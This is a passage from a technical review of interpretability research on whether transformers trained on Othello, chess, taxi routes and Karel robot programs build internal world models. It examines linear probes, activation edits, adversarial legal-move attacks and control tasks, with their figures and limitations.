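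The 1% cutoff may explain some of that failure. A good model of expert play should give legal but terrible moves a very low probability, and small differences between two histories could push a move across the cutoff. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, Vafa and colleagues let each model play whole games but replaced some of its moves with random legal ones. With 10% of moves replaced, 97% of the random-game model's games remained legal, compared with 5% of the championship model's. Replacing 1% of moves reduced the championship model's share of legal games from 100% to 66%.

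The taxi models score well on ordinary measures. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. A linear probe on its last layer identified which of 4,580 intersections the taxi was at with 91% accuracy, compared with 10% for an untrained model. But when random detours replaced 10% of its turns, only 8% of its routes were valid. The model trained on random walks handled the same detours without error, and 74% of its routes were valid even when detours replaced 75% of its turns.

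Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fit each model's routes. Even the map for the random-walk model had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. When they added errors to true routes at the same rate as the model made them, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just occasional slips by a system with the right map.

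### Why an accurate probe can coexist with these failures

Suppose an activation has two parts: s, which encodes the current intersection, and r, which encodes the route that led there. A probe can read s, ignore r and be right every time. If the model's output also depends on r, the model may still accept different continuations after two routes to the same place. Training pushes the probe to ignore differences in r, but nothing forces the model to do the same. Vafa and colleagues did not edit the activations, so the probe's 91% accuracy doesn't show that the taxi model uses the encoded intersection to choose its turns.

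The tests also use different inputs. The researchers built the routes for the compression test from random walks, which models trained on shortest routes rarely encounter. A representation that is accurate on familiar routes can be inaccurate on others.

Small discrepancies also add up over long continuations. If a model treats two histories differently at 1% of steps, the probability that it treats them alike through 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The compression test samples 30 continuations for each pair of histories and counts a single mismatch as failure. When the test compared only the next turn, the random-walk taxi model scored 100% instead of 50%. The test is strict, but the random-game Othello model shows that a transformer can pass it.

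A probe can also succeed on a state that differs from the one the model relies on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that several kinds of state may be decodable from the same activations. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained models further on a small sample, and checked how the models labelled other positions. The models tended to give the same label to boards that had the same legal next moves. If their generalisations had followed the board itself, they would have given the same label to two move lists that lead to the same board, and often different labels to different boards.

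This result is compatible with the successful edits. The board can be a step towards the set of legal moves, which is all that the original training rewarded, and further training may build on that set. But the result means that a board that a probe can read need not shape what the model learns next.

### One model trained on several rule sets

*MetaOthello* examines models that learned two games at once by training on random games of ordinary Othello mixed with games of a variant. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped row. In another, DelFlank, a move removes trapped discs from the board, and players may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.

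The experimenters trained a separate linear probe for each game, then used the ordinary Othello probe to edit boards in games of the variant. These edits changed the predicted moves almost as effectively as edits with the variant's own probe. This was true even for DelFlank, where the two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67 (identical directions would give 1). The models evidently use much the same representation of the board for both games.

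A third variant kept the rules but scrambled the tokens for the squares. The two probes' directions were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. But a single rotation of the activations, applied at any layer except the last, made the model continue an ordinary game with the correct moves in the scrambled notation. The two board representations had the same structure in different directions, so comparing probe weights directly would not have revealed the shared structure.

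Sharing a representation causes a difficulty when a move list is legal in both games but leads to different boards. The best prediction is then a mixture,

P(move) = P(game 1) P₁(move) + P(game 2) P₂(move)

where P₁ and P₂ divide the probability evenly among the legal moves of each game. In the model trained on ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, the experimenters traced the choice between games to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers. Before any move had settled which game it was, they looked at moves that were legal in only one of the two. Ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability on these moves. Steering the components raised its share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction, while steering a comparable attention head had no effect.

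The model seems to stop tracking the DelFlank board when a long move list is legal in both games. Such lists almost never come from DelFlank, because that game allows so many other moves. On these lists, the DelFlank probe's accuracy fell to about 67%, while the ordinary probe's stayed at about 99%. The moves determine both boards equally well, so a probe that could work out the DelFlank board by itself should have stayed accurate.

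A probe can also fail simply because the test inputs differ from its training inputs. But when the experimenters pushed the second layer's activations towards DelFlank, the same probe's accuracy rose to 77%, so at least part of its accuracy depended on what the model had computed.

### Decoding illegal moves

In November 2026, Cao and colleagues probed the random-game model for rule violations. They took positions from 800 games and replaced the actual move with an illegal one. Some of these moves were on occupied squares, some were on empty squares but trapped no discs, and some would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the activation at that move separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that also classified the type of violation was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

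Surprisingly, that probe was worst at recognising moves on occupied squares, which are usually the easiest violations to spot in a move list because the same square appears twice. Such cues also raise the accuracy a probe can reach without relying on the model's board, and only the part of the 89% above that baseline would be evidence about the board.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activation moves from one position to the next,

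dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

where zₜ is the activation at move t, and compares the steps from a given move onwards with those before it. After an illegal move, the steps tend to be shorter than usual for that stage of the game. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. For moves on empty squares that trapped nothing, the figure was 76%. One possible reason is that such moves leave the model with fewer changes to make to its board, but the experiment doesn't test this.

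The researchers generated 1,000 games by sampling from the model's predictions, and 115 contained an illegal move. That is about 0.2% per move, well above the 0.01% error rate for the model's top choice, because sampling sometimes selects an unlikely move. They also report a 7.1% probability of illegal moves at the end of the game, but this figure is cumulative, according to their appendix, so the risk at any single move is much lower. They have not yet tested whether pushing the activations towards a violation would make the model play an illegal move.

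## Chess: an accurate probe and a disputed causal role

A chess move usually changes only two squares, the one a piece leaves and the one it enters. In this respect, a chess board is easier to track than an Othello board, where a move can flip discs along several lines. But a chess square can be empty or hold any of six kinds of piece in either colour.

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) used prompts instead of a trained probe to test whether a language model tracks the board. They wrote games in UCI notation, which gives each move as a starting square and an ending square, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. After a list of moves, they added a starting square, such as f1, and read the model's next token as its prediction of where the piece there would move. Suppose f1 holds a bishop and g2 holds a pawn of the same color.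 A prediction of g1 suggests that the model has the wrong kind of piece on f1, because bishops move diagonally, while a prediction of g2 suggests that it has missed the pawn.

To test whether the model tracks where the pieces are, they inserted the letter of the piece being moved before some moves in the training games. At test time, they could add "N", for knight, and check whether the model's next token was a square with a knight on it.

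They trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 games and tested it on 1,000 positions, each more than 50 moves into an unseen game. The model predicted a legal ending square in 97.7% of cases for the piece the player actually moved next, and in 91.9% for other movable pieces. Given only a piece's letter, it predicted a correct starting square in 100% of cases for the type of piece actually moved and 99.6% for other types. With only 15,000 training games, accuracy for the actual moves fell to 74.0% on ending squares and 91.3% on starting squares.

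These answers are the model's own output, so a probe cannot have computed them, and the model must use whatever information produces them. But each prompt tests only one piece, and the model can give a wrong ending square either because it has lost track of a piece or because it has not learned a rule. The inserted letters also trained the model to report locations, which training on moves alone does not require. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) has since introduced a benchmark of 10 million games for training models and comparing them on the exact board state.

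### Reading the pieces and the players' skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained probes on two models, with 8 and 16 layers. The models learned from 16 million human games on the website Lichess, reading the usual notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") one character at a time. They chose legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively.

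A separate linear probe for each square and layer predicted one of 13 labels, the twelve pieces or "empty", from an activation of 512 numbers. Karvonen used the relative colours that had worked in Othello, with one set of probes for White's turns and another for Black's. An earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), reported 99.2% accuracy with relative labels and 86% with fixed white and black labels.

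The best probes labelled 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer model and 99.1% in the 8-layer model, compared with about 75% in untrained copies. At least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, so a probe can score fairly well without finding many pieces. But these probes also found the pieces, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed pieces and false reports) above 0.97 for every kind of piece, compared with 0.47 to 0.68 in the untrained networks.

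The untrained copy is probably too weak a baseline. In UCI notation, the last mention of a square nearly always shows whether it is occupied and by which side, so a reader has to trace earlier moves only to find the kind of piece. The notation in Karvonen's games gives the kind of piece but usually omits the starting square, so a reader must work out which knight went to f3. A predictor that used only the latest mention of each square would be a better comparison, but Karvonen did not measure one.

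Karvonen also probed for the players' skill, measured by Elo rating. A linear probe on activations between turns 25 and 35 separated players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy in the 16-layer model and 88.6% in the 8-layer model. Probes on untrained networks reached about 70%, so simple features of the text carry some information about skill. Unlike the board state, a player's rating can't be determined with certainty from the moves, so the best possible accuracy is below 100% by an unknown amount.

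### Deleting a piece and raising the level of play

To test whether the models use the board, Karvonen let a model choose a move and then deleted the piece it had chosen by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the activations. The text of the game stayed the same. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the edited 16-layer model's moves were legal on the board with the piece removed, compared with 40.5% without the edit. For the 8-layer model, the edit raised the share from 41.0% to 90.4%.

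This test is easier than the one in Othello, where the predictions had to match the whole set of legal moves. Here the model could score well just by moving another piece, since most such moves are legal on both boards. A stricter test is to count the moves that are legal only with the piece gone. These made up at least 6.6% of the edited 16-layer model's moves, since 92.0% were legal on the edited board and only 85.4% on the original. In these moves, another piece typically entered or crossed the square that the edit had emptied. Without the edit, only 0.1% of the model's moves were illegal on the original board. The edited model therefore did sometimes treat the square as empty. However, the edits could also affect other pieces, and in Karvonen's example they made other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

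For skill, Karvonen subtracted the average activations over 2,000 games between weak players from the average over 2,000 games between strong ones. The table shows the edited models' percentage scores in 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish, a chess program. A draw counts as half a win.

| Model and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
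| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Worse play is weak evidence because many kinds of damage would cause it, though more than 98% of the edited models' moves were still legal. The improvement after random openings is much harder to attribute to damage. Karvonen suggests that the models imitate whoever seems to be playing, and that random moves look like the work of weak players. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill. Directions taken from the probe raised the 16-layer model's score to 42.2%, almost as much as the averaged activations did. Either direction could also include other features that distinguish strong players' games, such as their choice of openings.

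### An adversary that plays only legal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) concluded in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that the boards their probes extracted had no causal role in most of their models. They trained 24 transformers with 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, using six collections of games and four training methods. Three of the collections contained random legal games, and the other three contained games by people or chess programs. The four methods trained models to predict either the next token or equal probabilities for all legal continuations, each with or without a board probe trained alongside the model.

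Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if its top choice is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single illegal top choice disproves soundness. To find such cases, they had an adversary play White against the model, using only legal moves. Its strongest strategy looks one move ahead and picks the move after which the model assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another strategy picks the move that gives the board probe the largest error. If the model chose its replies using the board that the probe reads, these errors should come with illegal replies.

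The table shows each strategy's success rate, in percent, against two of the models trained on next tokens. Each strategy started from 1,000 openings in the training games.

| How White chooses its moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most probable | 97.2 | about 39 |
| Misleads the board probe | 54.1 | about 6 |
| At random | 67.3 | 10.7 |
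| Plays the model's own top choice | 17.2 | 28.7 |

Both models choose legal moves in more than 99.8% of ordinary positions, but neither is sound. The model trained on human games resists attacks less well after unfamiliar openings. When the game began with 60 random moves, the strongest attack succeeded against it 86.4% of the time.

Misleading the probe had a lower success rate than playing at random, but the comparison is unfair because Balogh and Jelasity also count it as a success if the model wrongly predicts the end of the game. Random play against the first model produced games of 107 moves on average, compared with 44 for the attack on the probe, and many of the models become unreliable beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training. If we count only illegal moves, attacking the probe worked better than random play on 11 of the 12 models trained on random games.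 Against the model in the table, the rates were 13.4% for the attack on the probe and 9.3% for random play. The strongest attack reached 44.5%, so misleading the probe is still a fairly weak strategy.

Another possible explanation for its weakness is that the attack maximises the probe's error over all 64 squares, but the legality of a reply depends on only a few of them. An error about a rook in a far corner, for example, may not affect whether the reply is legal.

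### Illegal moves on a correctly read board

Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the illegal moves this attack produced were illegal on the board the probe read. For the human-game model, 81% of them were. Across all 24 models, the share ranged from 42.5% to 97.7%. (A sentence in the paper describes the ratio the other way round, but only this reading fits the paper's argument.) The probe was often right about the position when the model made an illegal move, which they take as further evidence that the model's moves don't depend on the probed board.

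A model can represent the board correctly and still make an illegal move. One of the most common errors was choosing a piece that couldn't legally move, for example because it was blocked or because moving it would leave the king in check. A human player who sees every piece can also overlook a check. Trying to move a piece from an empty square would be clearer evidence that the model represents the board incorrectly.

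Training a probe together with the model made the probe much more accurate but hardly improved the model. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the probe's accuracy rose from 95.5% to nearly 100%, while the model's rate of legal moves went from 99.86% to 99.85%. Joint training helped the model somewhat in unfamiliar positions. After 60 random moves, it lowered the success rate of the strongest attack on the human-game model from 86.4% to 79.7%, and the success rate of random play from 49.5% to 34.3%.

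In the experiments by Toshniwal and colleagues, piece letters in the training games helped much more when data were scarce. With 15,000 games, they raised the share of legal ending squares from 74.0% to 88.4%, but with 200,000 games the gain almost disappeared. The smallest collection in the later study has 500,000 games, so a large benefit was unlikely. Balogh and Jelasity also attached the probe to the last layer, so no later layer could use a better representation of the board.

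### Right angles in 768 dimensions

At the last layer, the same activation x goes to the board probe and to the matrix that scores the next token. Balogh and Jelasity computed the gradient of each one's loss,

g_board = ∇ₓ L_board

g_next = ∇ₓ L_next

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to x raises the loss fastest. The cosine of the angle θ between the two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine over 10,000 games was between 0 and 0.034 for every model.

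If we move x a small distance ε in the direction that most improves the probe's board, the next-token loss changes by about

ΔL_next ≈ −ε ‖g_next‖ cos θ

The cosine is 0.034, so this is about 3% of the improvement that the best step of the same length would give. Small corrections to the probed board at the last layer would therefore improve the model's predictions only slightly on average.

Nearly right angles are also to be expected by default, because two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.036 for 768 dimensions. An average cosine near zero also doesn't establish that the gradients are nearly at right angles in each position, since large positive and negative values can cancel out.

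The probe's gradient is a poor guide to where the board information lies, too. It can be written as

g_board = Σₛ Wₛ(pₛ − yₛ)

where the sum runs over the squares s, Wₛ holds the probe's weights, pₛ its predicted probabilities and yₛ the correct label. A square that the probe labels correctly and confidently adds almost nothing. The gradient therefore points mainly towards corrections of the probe's remaining errors, and the jointly trained probes on the largest collections have almost none.

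Balogh and Jelasity infer that the two tasks rely on independent subspaces of the activation, but right angles between single vectors can't establish this. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, although both have nonzero entries in the same two coordinates.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* compares edits along two directions in another chess transformer. The first direction was for pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing its king. The second was for the broader pattern of a king in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen. The two directions were nearly at right angles, but edits of the same size along the second had a larger effect on the model's evaluation of positions. The model's chosen move rarely changed, and neither the angle nor the change in evaluation established how the model chose it.

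A quantity can even determine the output and be at exact right angles to it at the last layer. Suppose an activation is (b, 0), where b is 1 if a square is occupied and 0 if it is empty. The next layer adds ReLU(b) to the second number, and the output reads only that number:

(b, 0) → (b, ReLU(b))

output = ReLU(b)

A probe at the end of the model can read b from the first number, so the probe's gradient points along the first axis. The output's gradient points along the second. Changing b at that point doesn't affect the output, because the model has already used it, but changing b one layer earlier does.

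### Edits in the middle and at the end

Karvonen's results show this pattern in a real model. The table gives the percentage of moves that were legal on the altered board when Karvonen edited only one layer of the 8-layer model. Without an edit, 41.0% were legal.

| Edited layer | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

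Edits at the last layer had almost no effect, which agrees with Balogh and Jelasity's measurements there. Edits in the middle layers, which Balogh and Jelasity didn't test, had a large effect. Their data are therefore compatible with Karvonen's, but don't support their claim about the model as a whole. Edits to Othello models had also stopped working in the last layers, although probes could still read the board there.

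The two studies used models of different sizes, with different notations and colour labels. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) reduced these differences in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. Like Balogh and Jelasity, they used a model with 12 layers, 768-number activations and UCI notation. Their linear probes peaked at 95% accuracy in the middle layers and reached 94% at the last layer.

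After Davis and colleagues deleted the piece that the model was about to move, 88.8% of its probability went to tokens that were legal on the altered board, compared with 41.0% before. Random vectors of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, so the effect wasn't general damage. However, Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, found that edits worked well only within a narrow range of strengths, and that this range shifted as the game went on.

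An accurate probe doesn't guarantee a working edit either. Davis and colleagues also trained probes on the output of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few components from a large set. The best of these probes reached 88% accuracy, but edits based on them left the share of legal moves at about 41%, practically the same as with no edit.

UCI notation creates a further difficulty for the deletion test. The next token is the starting square of a move, so deleting a piece on c1 might work only by lowering the score of the token c1. One of Davis and colleagues' examples avoids this problem. After the moves e2e4 and d7d5, the model gave 76% of its probability to moving White's e4 pawn, which could capture on d5. They then edited the representation of Black's pawns only, putting the d5 pawn back on d7 and moving the e7 pawn to e5, where it blocked the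 e4 pawn. After the edit, the model gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and favoured moving the d2 pawn. The edit hadn't changed the representation of the e4 pawn, so the model seems to have used the new position of the pawns around it. This is good evidence of the kind needed, but it is only one example.

### An experiment to separate the two readings

A decisive experiment would repeat such edits in thousands of positions, one layer at a time, in Balogh and Jelasity's own models. Each edit should change which moves are legal without altering the piece that would make them, for example by adding a blocker or removing a piece that shields the king. Random vectors of the same length would again be the control. The models trained to spread probability evenly over all legal continuations are especially suitable because the experimenter could compare their whole prediction with the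 legal moves on the altered board, as in Othello.

If the models use the board in their middle layers, the edits should work there and have less effect in the last layers, even where the probe remains accurate. If the edits fail at every layer, with accurate probes and a suitable range of edit strengths, that would support Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion for these models.

The games in which the adversary gets the model to play an illegal move could provide another test. The experimenter could read the board from a middle layer just before that move. If a relevant square is wrong, correcting it should make the illegal move less likely. If the board is right, the error probably lies in how the model applies the rules.

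Swapping activations between games would reduce the dependence on the probe's directions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes such swaps between slightly different positions with different best moves, in networks that receive the board as input. For a model that reads move lists, the two games should have histories as similar as possible, because swapping a whole activation also transfers information about the earlier moves and the players' skill.

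## Robot programs: a control that changes the meaning of instructions

Karel is a teaching language from the 1970s in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard (2024) used it in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* to test whether a probe reads the robot's state from a model or works it out from the instructions. They posted a first version in 2023 as *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*. Their grids are 8 × 8 squares and contain obstacles and markers. The robot can move one square forward (unless an obstacle blocks it), turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Jin and Rinard left out loops and conditions, so each instruction produces exactly one new state.

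Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 texts and trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict the next token in them. Each text contained five random starting grids, the final grid that a program produced from each, and then the program itself, which had six to ten instructions. The texts never showed the grids between the first and the last. On 10,000 new tasks, the trained model wrote a correct program, one that turned every starting grid into its final grid, 92.4% of the time.

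### Reading the robot's state

As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard saved its activations and ran the same instructions on the starting grids to find the correct states. They averaged the activations over all layers, which left 1,024 numbers per instruction. Their probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to its starting square, and whether it faced an obstacle. The score combines the three accuracies:

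score = (direction × position × obstacle)^(1/3)

At the end of training, the linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1%, and a probe with two hidden layers 82.3%. Much of the difference came from direction, which the linear probe got right only about half the time.

The strongest probe's accuracy in reading the robot's position fell from 93.3% after one instruction to 62.9% after eight. Jin and Rinard point out that one would expect this if the model were executing the program and its errors piled up. But a simple guess also does well early on. Only one of the five instructions can change the robot's position, so after the first instruction of a random program, always answering "has not moved" would be right at least 80% of the time.

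Jin and Rinard also considered whether the model was recalling final grids from its training. Training programs had at least six instructions, so the training data didn't include the result of any shorter program, yet the probes also worked on states after one to five instructions. However, the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six, which they take as a sign of some recall. The probes' success on the earlier states doesn't fully rule out recall there either, because marker instructions don't affect the three features. A training program with two movements and four marker instructions takes the robot to the same place as the two movements alone.

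### The instruction-record hypothesis

Under the rival explanation, the activations hold only the starting grids and a list of the instructions written so far, and the probe, which is trained on the correct states, learns to execute those instructions. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis.

A control task with random labels, like the one for grammar tags, can't test this. Random labels follow no rule, so even a probe with a perfect list of instructions couldn't work out the labels by executing them. It could only memorise the labels, and it would do badly whether or not the model represented the robot's state.

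Jin and Rinard therefore kept the programs and changed what the instructions mean:

| Instruction | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| move | move | move | turn left |
| putMarker | put down marker | put down marker | turn left |
| pickMarker | pick up marker | pick up marker | turn right |

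They recomputed every state under the new meanings, from the same starting grids, and trained new probes to predict these states from the same activations. The model never encountered the new meanings. If the activations hold only a list of the instructions, a new probe should learn to execute it about as well as the original probe did. If they hold the robot's state under the original meanings, the new probe should score lower, because that state is less useful for predicting the new one.

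In this example, a robot starts facing north with no obstacles nearby and runs the program turnRight, move, turnLeft. The table gives its position as steps east and steps north of the start, followed by its direction.

| After | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0), north | (0, 0), north | (0, 0), north |
| turnRight | (0, 0), east | (0, 0), west | (0, 1), north |
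| move | (1, 0), east | (−1, 0), west | (0, 1), west |
| turnLeft | (1, 0), north | (−1, 0), north | (0, 1), north |

The first two columns are equally easy for a probe that executes a list of instructions. A probe that reads the original state finds "one step east" in the activations when the correct answer under the flipped meanings is "one step west".

### Scores under the wrong meanings

The new probes scored lower in every case. These are the results for the current state, in percent:

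| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The instruction-record hypothesis predicts no gaps, so Jin and Rinard reject it. The gaps are evidence that the activations fit the original meanings better than the altered ones, and that some of this fit came from the model. However, the probe with two hidden layers kept 98% of its score under the flipped meanings and 92% under the adversarial ones, so its score of 82.3% under the original meanings would be a misleading measure of what the model had computed. If we treat the adversarial score as the floor, in Garg's sense, this probe recovered only about 26% of the headroom. With the flipped score as the floor, it recovered about 9%.

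Those shares may be too low, because a probe can also get the altered state by converting the original one. Number the directions 0 to 3 clockwise from north. If the robot starts in direction s and makes n more quarter turns to the right than to the left, its original direction d and its flipped direction d′ are

d = s + n

d′ = s − n = 2s − d

where both lines count modulo 4, so that 4 becomes 0 again. A nonlinear probe that reads s and d from the activations can therefore work out d′ without any list of instructions. A linear probe can't do this in general, for the same reason that it can't get the last digit of a sum from the two digits. A high score under the wrong meanings thus fits both a probe that executes a list and a probe that converts a state the model has computed. The control can show that the activations are not a bare list, but it can't say how much of the original score belongs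 to the model.

The adversarial meanings have a different weakness, which is that they make the programs harder to follow. Under the original meanings, a probe that executes instructions can ignore the marker instructions, which don't affect any of the three features. Under the adversarial meanings, every instruction is a move or a turn, and four of the five are turns, up from two. Even a probe that had only a list of the instructions might therefore score lower on the altered programs. Training the same probes directly on the written grids and instructions would show how large this effect is.

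The statistical evidence is also weaker than the many significance tests suggest. Jin and Rinard tested whether each gap grew with the model's share of correct programs over the second half of training. Most gaps did, but the trend was not significant for the strongest probe and the adversarial meanings (p = 0.17). All the tests use about nine snapshots of a single training run, and almost anything that improves with training would correlate with correctness.

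They also note that the flipped gap was close to zero early in training, when the model had learned little but the probes still scored well. But at one point the model answered every task with nine pickMarker instructions. That program has no turns, so it produces the same states under both meanings, and the gap at that point had to be near zero.

### The final grid as a cue

The prompt includes the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. Near the end of a program, the robot is usually close to that position, so a probe could use the final grids to predict the original states. The grids are much less helpful for predicting the altered states. The gaps could therefore arise even if the model's activations merely encoded the final grids.

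One of Jin and Rinard's additional experiments bears on this. They replaced every final grid in the prompt with an empty one and had the model read the random program behind each task instead of writing its own. The model then had no way to know the next instruction, so the fairest target is the state after the last instruction it had read:

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
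| Linear | 60.5 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| One hidden layer | 79.8 | 79.5 | 64.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.5 | 82.4 | 77.7 |

The flipped gap almost disappears. With the final grids visible, it had been 4.5 points for the linear probe and about 2 for the others on the same target. Jin and Rinard emphasise that the linear probe's remaining gap grew as the model improved, and that the flipped meanings are a very demanding comparison because one can often infer the flipped state from the original. But the flipped meanings, unlike the adversarial ones, keep the difficulty of execution the same, so the result weakens the case considerably. The adversarial gap remains large, at 4.8 to 15.1 points, but part of it may be due to the programs being harder. The model had also never seen empty final grids in training, so it may track the robot less well on these prompts.

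The model's success is separate evidence that it computes something about the robot. It writes a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks, and the instructions in each correct program must together produce the right result for five pairs of grids. That would be very hard without any information about what the instructions do, but it doesn't require a step-by-step record of the robot's position and direction.

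### States that the program has not reached

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state one and two instructions further ahead, before the model had written those instructions. They compared these probes with a baseline that is given the true current state and predicts that it will not change.

| Predictor | Current state | One ahead | Two ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
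| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Baseline | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only the probe with two hidden layers beat the baseline by any margin, and it did so only when predicting two instructions ahead, by 1.7 points. But the probes' scores fell much more slowly than the baseline's as they predicted further ahead, so the probes weren't just repeating the current state. Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations encode what the model "intends" to write.

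The final grids offer a simpler explanation here too. A probe that can read the robot's destination can use it to help predict where the robot will be in two steps, even if the model has no plan for getting there. Under the adversarial meanings, the strongest probe's score fell by 11.6 points for the state two steps ahead and by 6.2 points for the current state. Either a plan for the original program or a visible destination that helps prediction only under the original meanings would produce this pattern.

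Even the "current" state is slightly in the future, because the probe reads the activation from which the model will generate the instruction. When the model writes its own program, that activation determines the instruction, so a probe has access to information about which instruction comes next.

### Later probes on code

Later studies have probed models on ordinary code, often with weaker controls. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) trained linear probes to predict properties of programs that AI agents were editing. To check that the results didn't come from the probes' own learning, the experimenters retrained the probes on randomly permuted labels, but this guards only against memorising. They also tested whether probes trained on one collection of tasks worked on another, which better guards against cues specific to one collection.

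*CodeRL+* (2025) used probes to compare training methods for a 7-billion-parameter code model. The experimenters ran programs the model had written, recorded the final values of the numerical variables, and trained probes to predict these values from the activations at each variable's last appearance. They treated lower prediction error as better alignment with what the code does. But the probes' training and test data contained the same problems with different inputs, so a probe could learn what values a given problem tends to produce. A control that changes the meaning of instructions, for example by recomputing the values with plus and minus exchanged, would be a useful addition.

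*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) applies the idea to a model's answers instead of its activations. The benchmark keeps the programs identical but gives altered rules for their symbols in the prompt, to test whether models follow those rules or revert to the usual meanings. A model's failure on this test doesn't necessarily count against Jin and Rinard's result, since a model that has learned the usual meanings well may keep applying them despite the prompt.

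### Whether the model uses the state

Jin and Rinard call their control a "semantic probing intervention", but it changes only the probe's labels, not the model's activations, so it can't show whether the model uses the robot's state to choose instructions. Board edits in Othello-GPT did show that the model used the board state to choose moves. Rinard acknowledged this limitation of the robot experiments in MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, saying "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question".

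*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment that edited a taxi's position as represented inside a model that predicts routes. The experimenters chose two intersections, each one move from the same destination but requiring different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activation at layer 11 and added the other's. In 93.0% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that reaches the destination from the new intersection, compared with 0% without an edit and 8.0% with random intersections. The experimenters computed these directions from differences between average activations. Directions taken from probes worked at most 59.0% of the time. An equivalent test on the robot model would change the robot's represented heading from north to east and check whether the model adjusts the rest of its program to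 match.

Such edits can also reveal a computation that probes miss. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on programs made of assignments such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, followed by a question about one variable. The model answered more than 99.9% of new questions correctly. If it executed the programs line by line, a probe at the end of each line should recover every variable's value. The best linear probe recovered only 30.9% of assigned values, and it recovered the complete state in only 8.9% of cases.

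Wu and colleagues then swapped in activations from a copy of the program with a different number at the start of the chain. Depending on the layer, the answer changed to the new number when they made the swap at the 8, at a later link in the chain or at the question. Particular attention heads moved the number from one link to the next. When the number was on the program's first line, the model often copied it directly to the end instead of following the chain, a shortcut it had kept from earlier in training. The probes may have failed because they were used to read the whole state at the ends of lines, while the model stored the values at the variables.

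Information can also be readable when the model gives the wrong answer. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave the language model Pythia-1.4B six pairs of names and tasks, then some distracting text and a question about one name. The fully trained model answered 272 of 400 questions wrongly, and a probe read the correct task in 225 of those cases. Pushing the activation in the direction of the probe's answer raised the model's accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% in a test of the same size. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that the unedited model may not use that direction.

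## Clock arithmetic: checking probes against a computation that is known

Small networks can learn addition on a clock face, and researchers have worked out from the weights how some of them do it. We can therefore compare what a probe would find with what the network does. For Othello, chess and robot programs, researchers had to infer from probes and edits what a network computes, with no separate account to check the answer against.

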